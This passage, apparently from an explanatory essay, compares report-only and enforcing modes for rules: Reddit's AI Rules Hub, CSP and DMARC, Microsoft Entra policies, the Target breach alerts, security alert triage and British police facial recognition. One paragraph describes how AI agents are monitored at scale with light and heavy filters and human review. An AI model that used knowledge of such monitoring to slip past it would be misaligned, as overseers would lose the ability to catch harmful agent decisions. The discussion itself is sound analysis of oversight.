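A language model can apply a rule's text directly, so it doesn't need to learn from past removals. Reddit is testing this approach in Rules Hub, which judges whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators can have it send suspected violations to the queue, filter them or remove them, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). They can also test a rule on older posts before switching it on and read logs of why the system acted.

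Reddit has tried Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities and has opened it to all new communities. It plans a wider release later this year, but says the system isn't ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that the company has also promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested replacements with moderators. Neither article reports an error rate or how many moderators chose the queue over automatic removal.

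Judging by the written rule creates a different problem. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out that stated rules rarely capture moderators' criteria in full, and that two subreddits may both have a rule such as "Be civil" but draw the line in different places. Moderators also consider things outside the post, such as the author's history and neighbouring threads, according to *Collective Intelligence Online* (2026). Rules Hub could follow the text correctly and still remove jokes that a community's regulars enjoy.

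*MoMoE* (2025) presents a system that combines several specialised language models and explains its verdicts to moderators. The paper criticises current AI tools for treating moderation as a fully automated task and overlooking moderators' knowledge of their communities. In tests, a version with models specialised in particular communities varied in performance from one community to another, while a version with models specialised in types of violation was more consistent.

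Such explanations may help a moderator spot a misreading, but they don't make a language model as easy to correct as AutoModerator. When AutoModerator wrongly matches a word, she can delete that word from the list. With a language model, she has to reword the rule and run it again, and the new wording may change the verdict on posts the model previously judged correctly. Keeping a fixed set of old posts, with the team's agreed verdicts, would let her check for this each time.

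### Users who change what they write

Replaying a new rule on old posts cannot show how people will respond to it. Song and colleagues note that users get around word filters with abbreviations and deliberate misspellings, and moderators then add the new spellings to the list. A replay is therefore likely to overstate a rule's recall, as is a trial in shadow mode.

Users can also adapt in ways that moderators want. The moderators of r/NixOS, a subreddit about an operating system, switched on a bot that messages them and replies publicly when a comment appears to break the code of conduct. In *Automating Moderation on Reddit*, a discussion on the project's forum, one participant reported that people often edited their comments after a warning. The bot also made some mistakes, mostly over irony and swearing. The report is one person's impression, but a replay could not have shown these edits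 and would have counted each of those comments as one to remove.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a Reddit tool that responds even earlier, comparing a draft with the moderators' rules while the user is still trying to post. A newcomer can then fix an honest mistake, so some violations never reach the queue. A spammer could presumably use the same feedback to find wording that no rule matches.

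A moderator can deal with part of the problem by first trying a draft rule on old posts. This takes minutes and would expose a rule that matches most of the subreddit. She can then set the rule to report new posts for a few weeks, which tests it on current language and events without hiding anything. Once the rule starts removing posts, she would have to keep reading a sample of those it lets through to notice evasion.

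## Report-only rules for websites, email and sign-ins

Outsiders can't see whether a subreddit's AutoModerator rule reports posts or removes them. Rules for websites and email are easier to study, because a website sends its rules to every visitor's browser and a domain publishes its rules for every mail server. Researchers can crawl a million sites and count how many are testing a rule and how many enforce it.

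Two widely used standards have a trial setting. Content Security Policy (CSP) controls what a web page may load, and DMARC controls how mail servers treat messages with a forged sender. In both, the site or domain owner writes the rule, but other people's software applies it. The owner gets a report only after the page has loaded or the message has arrived. As in silent mode, that is too late to decide what happens to that page or message, but the owner can still decide whether to change or enforce the rule.

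### One script on one page

Suppose someone posts a reply containing hidden code on the gardening forum, and the forum's software fails to remove the code. Every reader's browser then runs the code as if it came from the forum, and the code could take over readers' accounts. CSP limits such attacks by listing the sources from which a page may load scripts. As Roth, Barron and colleagues explain in *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), a site can send this list in either of two headers, which are instructions that accompany a page. Browsers enforce the ordinary header but only log violations of the report-only one.

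The forum might allow scripts only from its own server and forget about a weather widget that another company supplies. With the report-only header, a visit goes as follows:

1. The visitor's browser requests a page, and the forum's server sends it along with the policy.
2. The browser finds that the page loads a script from the weather company, which isn't on the list.
3. The browser runs the script anyway.
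4. The browser sends a report to an address that the policy names. The report gives the page, the rule, the script's source and the fact that the policy was only on trial.

With the ordinary header, the browser would block the script at step 3, and the widget would vanish from the page.

The report contains several fields of an intended-action record, but it doesn't show whether the script belongs on the page. An attacker's script would produce the same kind of report as the weather widget, so somebody has to recognise the source. Some reports concern scripts the forum never chose, such as those a visitor's browser extension adds. If 100,000 people open a page with one forgotten widget, the forum could get 100,000 reports of a single fault.

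### One day of mail

The sender's address on an email is text that anyone can type. To make forgery detectable, a domain's owner can list the servers that may send its mail and have them sign each message. A message passes DMARC if at least one of these checks succeeds for the domain in the visible sender's address. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail:

- *none* asks for no special treatment;
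- *quarantine* asks the receiving server to treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder;
- *reject* asks the server to refuse it.

Under any of the three, mail providers can send the owner aggregate reports, usually once a day. A report lists the internet address of each server that sent mail in the domain's name, how many messages it sent, whether they passed and what the provider did with them. It doesn't include the messages. One provider's report to the gardening forum might contain the first three columns below, but the forum has to work out the fourth.

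| Sending server | Messages | DMARC check | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum's own | 4,000 | Pass | Password resets and notices |
| A newsletter company's | 900 | Fail | Genuine, but nobody set up the signature |
| An unknown server | 60 | Fail | Probably forged |

If the forum had set its policy to reject, the provider would have refused 960 messages, 900 of them genuine. The rule's precision that day would have been about 6%. The forum can fix this without changing the rule by having the newsletter company sign its messages properly, after which only the 60 suspicious ones would fail. With a spam classifier, the forum would have to retrain the model or raise its threshold.

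Even when a domain's DMARC policy is reject, the receiving service decides what to do with a message that fails. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, describes a test message that claimed to come from state.gov, the US State Department's domain. The message failed DMARC and the domain's policy was reject, but the receiving service delivered it as spam. Some services also let users accept mail from a chosen domain even when it fails. Gmail and iCloud allowed this for domains set to none or quarantine but not for those set to reject, so moving a domain from quarantine to reject removed the exception on those two services.

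### Monitoring and enforcement in 2026

Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, reports on a crawl of the web's million most popular sites, of which 819,002 responded.

| Setting | Sites | Share of responding sites |
|---|---|---|
| CSP, ordinary header | 170,057 | 20.8% |
| CSP, report-only header | 9,979 | 1.2% |
| DMARC, none | 204,769 | 25.0% |
| DMARC, quarantine | 100,134 | 12.2% |
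| DMARC, reject | 93,264 | 11.4% |

Sites with an enforced CSP outnumber those with a report-only one by about 17 to 1, though some sites may send both headers. For just over half of the domains that publish a DMARC record, the owners request no action against forged mail.

The CSP figures make enforcement look more common than it is, because many enforced policies do little about scripts. According to HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter in a yearly survey of the web, 21.9% of sites had a CSP in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Most used it to make browsers load content over encrypted connections or to control which other sites could embed their pages. Among sites that set rules for scripts, 92% allowed inline scripts, code written into the page itself. The hidden code in the forum reply would be an inline script, so such a policy would usually let it run. The 92% figure somewhat overstates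 the problem, because browsers ignore this permission when a policy also uses certain stricter features.

Only 4.8% of the CSP policies in Helme's crawl name an address for reports. If one of the others blocks a legitimate script, the site's owner will probably find out from a complaint. DMARC reports need an address too, and Helme doesn't say how many domains have one. An owner who sets a domain's DMARC policy to none without giving an address neither stops forged mail nor learns about it, so they aren't really monitoring.

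*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found 35,363 DMARC domains set to none among the million most popular sites of the time, 4,603 set to quarantine and 5,614 set to reject, so about 78% requested no action. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) put the share set to none at 49.68% and the share set to reject at 37.14%, higher than in Helme's crawl. The three studies used different lists of domains, so the differences between them aren't a reliable trend.

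The share of domains set to none can also stay the same while many domains move to enforcement. Suppose 100,000 domains have a DMARC record and half are set to none. Over a year, 10,000 of that half move to quarantine or reject, while 20,000 new domains join at none. The share set to none is still 50%, although a fifth of the original monitoring domains began to enforce. Report URI's *Ten years of web security* says the 204,769 domains "never left monitor-only mode", but a single crawl cannot show that, because some may have tried quarantine, lost genuine mail and gone back. Helme runs Report URI, which sells a service for handling such reports, and so has an interest in the problem.

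### How many trials end in enforcement

Researchers have to follow the same sites over time to measure promotion. Roth and colleagues did this for CSP with the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages along with their headers. They tracked 10,000 popular sites from 2012 through 2018 and found 449 that had tried a report-only policy restricting scripts or other content.

| What the 449 sites did afterwards | Sites | Share |
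|---|---|---|
| Never enforced any CSP | 233 | 52% |
| Enforced a CSP that restricted content | 130 | 29% |
| Enforced a CSP only for encryption or embedding | 86 | 19% |

The paper's introduction gives a different number for the first group, 251 sites or 56%, and doesn't explain the difference. Later work, including *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), has repeated the higher figure. By either count, more than half of the trials hadn't led to enforcement by the end of 2018.

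Some of the 233 sites may just have needed more time. Airbnb first sent a report-only policy in November 2014, with 17 permitted sources of scripts. The list had grown to 21 by March 2015, and Airbnb then replaced it with a looser policy that permitted any source using an encrypted connection. It began enforcing the loose policy in May, switched it off eight days later and restored it after another two weeks. In January 2018, Airbnb enforced a limited list for three days before reverting to the loose policy. That March, 40 months after the trial began, it enforced a limited list again and kept it. If a site had started in 2017 and taken as long, the study would have counted its trial as a failure.

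Airbnb's history also shows that the 29% figure overstates success. Roth and colleagues counted any enforced policy with rules for scripts or general content, however loose. The policy Airbnb enforced for most of 2015 to 2017 let any encrypted site supply scripts, so it gave little protection against injected code.

A site can also move from enforcement back to report-only mode. ResearchGate, a social network for scientists, made 29 different attempts at an enforced policy, then switched to report-only in September 2018 and dropped CSP in November.

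Roth and colleagues conclude that the complexity of CSP deters site owners. That fits Airbnb and ResearchGate, but an abandoned trial can still be useful. Of the 86 sites that enforced a CSP only for other purposes, 79 had already tested those purposes in report-only mode and dropped only the content rules. AliExpress, an online shop, tried a list of up to 35 sources and ended up enforcing only encrypted connections. These trials were useful if the reports showed owners that a strict list would break their pages, but the study cannot distinguish those owners from ones who never read the reports.

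Many sites enforced a CSP without first testing it in report-only mode. Throughout the period, more sites enforced a policy than tested one, and even fewer ran an enforced and a report-only policy side by side. Roth and colleagues suspect that skipping the test is one reason so many enforced policies were loose, since owners who hadn't tested a strict rule chose one that was unlikely to break anything.

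### Why owners keep monitoring

Before enforcing a list of scripts or mail servers, an owner has to know everything that belongs on it. The forum's volunteers may have forgotten who added the weather widget. A company may have separate suppliers for invoices, job applications and customer surveys, all sending mail in its name. Some send so rarely that a month of reports will probably miss them. A supplier that mails tax forms once a year has about a one-in-twelve chance of appearing in any given month.

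The list also goes out of date. Airbnb changed its policy 222 times between May 2015 and December 2017, mostly to update the digital fingerprints that browsers used to recognise its inline scripts. Roth and colleagues tried to trace 106 changes in its list of permitted sites to changes on its start page. They succeeded for only 10, and for 15 more after following the page's links. If researchers with years of archived pages couldn't explain most of the changes, an employee may struggle to explain one from a single violation report.

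*The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national cyber security rules, describes collecting and interpreting DMARC reports as the most expensive step in running the email standard. The UK government took over that work for public bodies through a service called Mail Check, which the paper says is widely credited with the rapid adoption of DMARC on government domains. That is plausible, because a team that sees many organisations' reports needs to identify each newsletter company only once. Still, adopting DMARC may only mean publishing a record with its policy set to none.

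Domain owners also have little incentive to move from a policy of none to enforcement. If a company enforces a faulty mail policy, its invoices go missing and its customers complain, but if it stays at none, most of the harm from forged mail falls on the people who receive it. Some large mail providers require bulk senders to publish a DMARC record but accept one set to none, so a sender can meet the requirement without enforcing anything.

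### What reports are worth without enforcement

Reports can be useful even if the owner never enforces the rule. The aggregate report showed that the forum's newsletter lacked a proper signature, and adding one could help it reach readers whose mail providers distrust unsigned mail. A CSP report could expose a script that an intruder had added to a payment page. In both cases, the owner can fix the problem at its source, which quarantining the mail or blocking the script would not do.

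A site can also run a report-only policy alongside an enforced one, much as Amazon's AgentCore lets operators run log-only rules alongside active ones. When Airbnb began enforcing its limited list, it continued to test a different policy in report-only mode. This keeps a site's existing protection in place while its operators learn what a stricter rule would break.

How long an owner can reasonably keep monitoring without enforcement depends on how much forged mail the domain attracts. A bank whose customers regularly receive forged messages has a much weaker case for waiting than a small club that nobody impersonates. After several months in which every reported failure was a forgery, the owner will learn little from more monitoring.

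Reports also don't show when a permitted source has become dangerous. Roth and colleagues examined 373 sites whose policies listed permitted domains for scripts and found that 50 had at some point permitted a domain that an attacker could have abused. Zomato, a restaurant guide, permitted scripts from sushissl.com, which was open to abuse for 39 days because it was unregistered. If an attacker had bought the domain and served malicious code from it, browsers would have run the code and reported no violation, because the domain was on the list.

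### Microsoft sets a date

When a trial setting has no end date, the owner has to decide when to start enforcement. Microsoft tried a different approach with sign-ins to Entra, the service that many organisations use to manage their employees' accounts. Entra's Conditional Access policies are if-then rules. For example, if an administrator opens a management site, Entra requires multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

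Microsoft (2023) found that persuasion hardly worked. In 2017, only 0.7% of its business users signed in with a second proof of identity. A year after it made the feature free in 2018, the figure was 1.8%. In 2019, Microsoft began switching on basic protections for new customers, and more than 80% of them left these on. By late 2023, usage had passed 37%, and Microsoft attributed more than half of it to these defaults, though changes in work during the pandemic also helped. The company reported 80% fewer account compromises at organisations with the defaults than at those without. These are Microsoft's internal figures, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

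In November 2023, Microsoft announced three ready-made policies that required multifactor authentication in different situations. It would add them to customers' accounts in report-only mode and switch them on after 90 days unless an administrator opted out. During that time, administrators could check the sign-in logs to see what effect each policy would have, and exclude certain users. A DMARC policy of none, by contrast, stays in place until someone changes it.

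Microsoft postponed the first deadline. Petri's *Microsoft to Enable Automatic Conditional Access Policies for Entra ID Customers* reported that Microsoft would activate the policies in February and March 2024. *Act now* (Gupta, 2024), a post by the Microsoft manager responsible, reported that by mid-March the policies were in report-only mode for more than 500,000 customer accounts. Customers had asked for more time, so Microsoft extended the report-only period without naming a new date and promised 28 days' notice before enforcement. It also agreed not to enforce a policy where the customer already had one at least as strict.

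Gupta also reported that more than 900,000 users now had multifactor authentication because administrators had acted early. That is fewer than two per customer account, but one of the policies covered only administrators, so the average doesn't show how many organisations acted. Gupta didn't say how many opted out. One administrator commented on the post that he had switched the policies off because he couldn't add a new employee to them, and had kept the rules he had used for years.

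Microsoft has since shortened the trial period from at least 90 days, in its November 2024 documentation, to 45 days in the May 2026 version. In August, the company cut that to 30 days and the advance notice from 28 days to two weeks, according to Entra Diff's *Managed Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation. Microsoft has also added a managed policy, still in preview, that blocks AI agents it rates as high-risk.

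### When the date arrives

One of the later policies blocks device code flow, which lets people start signing in on one device and finish on another. It suits meeting-room screens without a keyboard, but attackers also use it to trick people into granting access. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers rarely use the method but attackers often do. *Policy changes for Microsoft Teams devices using device code flow authentication* (April 2025), by Microsoft employee dimehta, warned organisations that they would have at least 45 days before enforcement and advised those using certain Android devices to prepare lists of exceptions.

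The warning didn't prevent every failure. Neowin's *Microsoft changes hit Teams Android devices* describes how to restore sign-in on Android meeting equipment after the policy had taken effect. Administrators had to set the policy back to report-only or off and restart each device up to three times. If a device still couldn't sign in, they had to erase it and set it up again. The article doesn't give the number of organisations affected.

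A report-only log might not have shown the affected equipment, because it records only sign-ins during the trial. If a meeting-room screen signs in once every 90 days, a 45-day trial has a 50% chance of recording it, and a 30-day trial has a 33% chance. An administrator could find the missing devices by checking the log against a list of the organisation's equipment.

A fixed date works best for a rule that suits nearly everyone. Almost any organisation can ask its administrators for a second proof of identity, but nobody outside the gardening forum knows which scripts its pages need. Browser makers have also changed defaults for the whole web where a general rule was possible. In early 2020, Chrome began applying a stricter rule to cookies, the small files that sites store in a browser, when a site hadn't set its own. A study summarised in *Fetch Me If You Can* found that sites then became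 slower to set their own rules. Only 18.94% had done so by the end of the study, but Chrome protected the rest by default.

An automatic deadline also changes who is answerable for a lockout. A company that moves its own mail domain to reject has chosen to enforce the rule, but when Microsoft switches on a policy that an administrator never opened, Microsoft wrote the rule and chose the date, and the administrator let that date pass without acting. Entra's audit log at least lists Microsoft's changes under the name "Microsoft Managed Policy Manager", so an organisation can tell them apart from its own.

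## The 2013 Target breach: correct alerts that nobody acted on

In November 2013, thieves broke into the network of Target, a large US retail chain, and began copying customers' payment card details. Security software detected some of their malware and alerted Target's staff, but the malware stayed in place for another two weeks. The alerts lost most of their value within days because they concerned a theft in progress, whereas the owner of a mail domain can read a DMARC report weeks late and still fix the fault.

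Much of the public account comes from *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff. The staff compiled it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details rest on a single news story.

### From a contractor's password to 40 million cards

The thieves apparently got in through Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They infected Fazio's computers by email and stole its login details. Inside Target's network, they put one program on the cash registers to copy card data and another on a server to move the data out.

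| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12 | The thieves enter Target's network |
| November 15–28 | They try their malware on a small number of registers |
| About November 28 | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| November 30 | Most registers now carry the malware. The thieves install three versions of the program that moves data out, and a detection system made by the security company FireEye raises alerts |
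| December 2 | Card data starts leaving the network. Around midnight the thieves update their program twice, and FireEye's system raises more alerts |
| December 12 | The US Justice Department warns Target about suspicious card activity |
| December 15 | Target confirms the breach and removes the malware from nearly all registers |
| December 19 | Target tells the public, a day after the journalist Brian Krebs broke the story |

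The thieves took data from about 40 million payment cards and contact details for up to 70 million customers. The committee's staff added the two figures to get "as many as 110 million" people, which counts some people twice. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, put the overlap at 12 million or more in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a March 2014 hearing. The thieves therefore took data on at most 98 million people.

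### What Target confirmed

The story of the ignored alerts comes mainly from Bloomberg Businessweek. It reported that Target's security team in Bangalore received the FireEye alerts on November 30 and passed them to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, noted that Businessweek had relied mostly on unnamed sources.

Target spokeswoman Molly Snyder acknowledged that a small amount of the thieves' activity had reached the security team, according to *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, a Reuters report in the Philadelphia Inquirer. She said the team had "evaluated and acted upon" it and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", but she didn't say what the action was. The committee's staff had concluded that Target appeared to have failed to respond to several warnings. By Target's account, its employees did respond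 but misjudged what they saw.

Businessweek also reported that FireEye's system could delete malware automatically and that Target's security team had switched this function off. Its sources were two people who had audited the system's role after the breach. FireEye declined to comment, and Mulligan's prepared testimony doesn't mention the setting.

Mulligan did dispute one criticism. When the committee's chairman, Senator Rockefeller, asked him to acknowledge that Target had failed to monitor its network properly, Mulligan said he understood that the network had been properly segmented, meaning it was divided so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach the others. The network had passed an industry audit two months before the attack. He admitted he couldn't explain how the thieves had still reached the registers.

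### Two days to act

About two days passed between the first FireEye alerts, on November 30, and the first transfer of card data out of the network. If someone had disconnected the server in that time, most of the data might never have left. A time limit for answering the alerts would have helped only if it was well under two days and counted weekend hours, since November 30 fell on the weekend after Thanksgiving. No public account mentions such a limit.

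No account identifies a person who was responsible for resolving the alert. When one team passes an alert to another, each can assume that the other is handling it, although nobody has shown that this happened at Target. Rockefeller asked who had been ultimately responsible for data security, and Mulligan replied that several teams worked on it and reported to several executives. Edith Ramirez, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at the same hearing that every data security program needs at least one person in charge.

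The person who receives an alert also needs the authority to act on it. During the busiest shopping season, an analyst who suspects that a server is compromised may hesitate to disconnect it without a manager's consent, and the manager may be asleep. A company can list in advance the machines that an analyst may isolate without asking.

Finally, the system needs a default for when nobody answers. In FastComments' approval queue, an unanswered request to ban someone expires without effect, which is sensible because the commenter can do little harm in the meantime. For a suspected theft, the better default is to act. For example, after four hours without an answer, software could have blocked the server from sending files to any address not on an approved list. The committee's staff suggested such a list for file transfers and noted that it could have stopped uploads to a server in Russia.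 Blocking a connection is also easier to reverse than deleting a file.

By Target's account, though, these arrangements might not have been enough, because a default takes effect only if nobody answers, and Target's team had given the wrong answer. The team needed better evidence. FireEye's system had given the malware the generic label "malware.binary", and two security consultants told Reuters that such alerts rarely worry security staff because they contain so little information.

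Symantec's software had also flagged the same server about two days earlier, and FireEye's system had reportedly identified the outside servers to which the thieves planned to send the data. Anyone who saw all of this together would have had good reason to investigate. Target could have made an investigation more likely with a rule that reopened a closed alert whenever a second product flagged the same machine.

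### Were Target's analysts tired of alerts?

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention to alerts when there are many and most are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines it more formally as beginning when at least one of several measures passes a limit. The measures include the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge to be malicious and the fall in the quality of their decisions. Each site sets its own limits, so a company can use the definition to monitor its own team, but not to find out how common alert fatigue is across companies.

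The evidence that alert fatigue caused Target's mistake is circumstantial. The committee's staff thought employees might have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also suggests that the team may have been sceptical of the alert. Neither the staff nor the paper had figures on how many of Target's alerts were false.

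Target reported that its systems logged more than a billion events a day, that software narrowed these to a few hundred for the security staff, and that the staff opened dozens of cases. At ten minutes each, 300 alerts would take 50 hours, a day's work for about seven people. A company of Target's size could afford that, so volume alone is a weak explanation for why nobody acted. But if nearly all the alerts were false every day, the analysts may have stopped expecting to find a real one.

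### The evidence on false alarms

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres, recruited through senior managers rather than at random.

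The 99% in the study's title is one interviewee's estimate for the alarms at their own centre, not a measurement. Vectra AI, which sells detection products, quotes the interviewee in *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a significant problem.

Part of the disagreement may come from the term "false positive". Alahmadi and colleagues found that practitioners attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects something that the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. If an operator counted such alerts as correct because the outdated Java was really there, the rule would look ready to promote from notify-only to enforcement. Once enforced, the rule would remove Java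 and break the old system.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured how well people judged whether simulated alarms were real. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision and took 40% longer. The two groups didn't differ significantly in sensitivity, the share of real alarms they recognised.

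The second group's precision could have been lower even if it paid just as much attention, because more of its alarms were false. Suppose people in both groups accept 80% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones. With 50% false alarms, 80% of the alarms they accept are real. With 86% false alarms, only 39% are. The experiment shows that false alarms slow analysts down and make their verdicts less reliable, but it gives no clear evidence that people began to overlook real attacks. That might take months of false alarms, which an experiment of this kind is unlikely to reproduce.

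### Letting software sort the alerts

The base-rate problem is severe in network security. Yang, Iyer and Wang analysed the logs of one operations centre from 2018 to 2022 and found 115 million alerts, about 79,000 a day, and 11 successful attacks, or about ten million alerts for every successful attack. The other alerts were not all false, because a failed attack can also set off a correct alert, and one successful attack may set off many.

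No team can read 79,000 alerts a day, so software has to sort them first. Even if it closed 999 of every 1,000 and never closed a real one, people would still have to read 79 a day, or more than 10,000 for each successful attack. Automated triage can therefore make the work manageable while most of the remaining alerts are still not worth acting on.

It also creates a new way to miss an attack, because nobody sees the alerts that the software closes. If the software had a 5% chance of wrongly closing all the alerts about any given attack, it would have a 43% chance of hiding at least one of 11 attacks. Reading a random sample of closed alerts would rarely reveal these mistakes, because real attacks are rare. Planting simulated attacks would be a better test, as it would have been for Wu's monitor.

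Another approach is to correct the rules that cause the false alarms. In a 2026 survey of 307 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the company Anvilogic, 66% of false positives came from vendor-supplied rules, according to Vectra AI. A company that adapts those rules to its own network might remove many false alarms before any triage. The problem seems to be growing. In a 2025 SANS survey, also cited by Vectra AI, 20% of respondents encountered false positives very frequently, up from 13% a year earlier.

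Companies that monitor AI agents may soon face the same workload. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends monitoring most heavily where an agent could do the most harm. It cites Anthropic's filters for its AI models, which run a light check on everything and a more computationally intensive one only on what looks risky. This reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. Flagged cases still need human judgement. If software flags an agent that handles new customers at a bank, for example, a reviewer who knows the subject must decide whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory.

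### Why Target could reasonably leave automatic deletion off

The two consultants who spoke to Reuters, Shane Shook and John Strand, said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers had switched off automatic deletion. The system was known to mistake legitimate data for malware, and an automatic response could then halt a company's email and web traffic. Alahmadi and colleagues also say that disabling this feature is common because most operations centres want to avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business.

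Target had particular reasons for caution. It had installed the FireEye system only months earlier, so it had little evidence of how often the system was wrong on its network. If the system had deleted a file the registers needed, Target might have been unable to take payments during its busiest weeks. A faulty rule can also delete a file from every machine that has it before anyone notices, whereas an analyst who misjudges the file may delete it from only one.

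Deletion might not have stopped the theft. The thieves updated their program twice and might have replaced a deleted copy with a version that the system didn't recognise. The malware on the registers would also have kept copying cards unless Target found that too.

Leaving automatic deletion off was therefore defensible, but it made Target depend on people to respond in time. Strand told Reuters that customers have to "watch it and monitor it". If Target could not ensure that someone would check each serious alert within hours, it had a much weaker case for relying on notification alone.

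### When a missed violation costs more

The break-even calculation for a ban on deleting databases assumed that nobody could step in before the harm was done. A fuller model also counts the violations that people stop in time. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are correct and *r* the share of correct alerts that people act on in time. Let *M* be the cost of a missed violation and *W* the cost of a wrongful action. Notify-only mode then costs an average of *p*(1 − *r*)*M* per alert in missed violations, and enforcing mode costs (1 − *p*)*W* in wrongful actions. Enforcement is cheaper when

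*M* / *W* > (1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *r*)).

The table shows how many times more a missed violation must cost than a wrongful action before enforcement becomes the cheaper choice.

| Alerts that are correct | People stop 90% of violations in time | People stop 50% | People stop none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 198 | 99 |
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The model leaves out the time reviewers spend and any wrongful actions they take, and including either would favour enforcement. It also assumes that automatic actions always work, which already favours enforcement.

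How well people respond to alerts matters as much as the detector's precision. If 10% of alerts are correct and people stop 90% of violations in time, notify-only mode is the better choice unless a missed violation does more than 90 times as much harm as a wrongful action. If the same people are overloaded and stop none, the threshold falls to nine times as much harm. An operator who chose notify-only mode when the team was attentive should reconsider if response times get longer.

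Target recorded $61 million in costs from the breach in the quarter it happened. If 1% of its alerts were correct and nobody responded to any of them, automatic deletion would have been worthwhile if a wrongful deletion cost less than about $616,000 on average. This assumes that every correct alert was for a theft costing about $61 million, but most malware does far less damage, and the security team couldn't know in advance which alert would be expensive. If a typical missed infection cost $50,000 and people stopped 90% of infections in time, automatic deletion would be worthwhile only if a wrongful deletion cost less than about $50.

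Target's own figures also omit losses that fall on others. At the hearing, Senator McCaskill cited an estimate that the breach had cost banks and credit unions about $200 million, more than three times what Target had recorded. Card networks can shift only part of such costs back to a retailer that broke their security rules. Because a retailer bears the full cost of a wrongful deletion that stops its sales but only some of the cost of a missed theft, it will tend to choose notify-only mode even in some cases where enforcement would be better overall.

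The balance between wrongful blocks and missed violations can also differ between machines in the same company. Employees run many kinds of software on office computers, so a rule that blocked every unfamiliar program would often be wrong. A cash register needs only a few programs, so any other program on it is suspicious. After the breach, Target sped up installing software that lets its registers run only approved programs. This enforced a narrow rule on the machines where a wrongful block was least likely and a missed violation had done the most harm.

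## Live facial recognition: the machine alerts and an officer decides

British police use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in passing crowds. The software compares each face with a list of photographs and alerts officers to a likely match. It works in notify-only mode because it cannot stop or arrest anyone. An officer has to act on an alert before the person walks away, whereas Target's security team had about two days to act on its first alerts. An officer who is unsure about a face may also have to stop the person to check, while a forum moderator can reread a post without disturbing its author.

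### One alert near London Bridge

On February 23, 2024, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old community worker, near London Bridge station. He later took the force to court. The judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe what happened to him and how the system works:

1. Officers draw up a watchlist of people they are looking for. Under the Met's current policy they do this less than 24 hours before a deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*.
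2. A camera captures the faces of people walking past, and the software turns each face into a set of numbers.
3. The software compares those numbers with the ones for each photograph on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score.
4. If no score reaches a preset threshold, the software deletes the numbers and blurs the face on the officers' screen.
5. If a score reaches the threshold, the software raises an alert, and officers compare the two images.
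6. The officers let the person walk on or stop them.

The software had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement.

| Record | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Face data of people who match nobody | The software deletes it at once |
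| The watchlist | The Met deletes it straight after the deployment |
| Data on a match | Police keep it for up to 24 hours, as the journalist Brian Sims reported in 2023 |
| Totals of faces, false alerts and arrests | The Met publishes them |

The deletions protect the privacy of people whom the police have no reason to identify, but they also leave little in the intended-action record. Once the data on a match are gone, a reviewer can no longer compare the two faces and judge whether the officer should have noticed the difference.

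### A year of alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the force's latest annual figures, which cover September 2024 to September 2025. The force reports that it scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. Ten people set off false alerts. Officers didn't stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

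The announcement doesn't give the total number of alerts. If each arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, of which at most about 1% were false. That assumption may not always hold. In August 2026, police in Suffolk recorded two arrests during a deployment that produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

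A correct alert means only that the software found the right person, who may have done nothing wrong. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, the Met stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 stops resemble "benign triggers" in network security, which are correct detections that need no action. These stops count as neither arrests nor false alerts.

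### Two error rates for the same alerts

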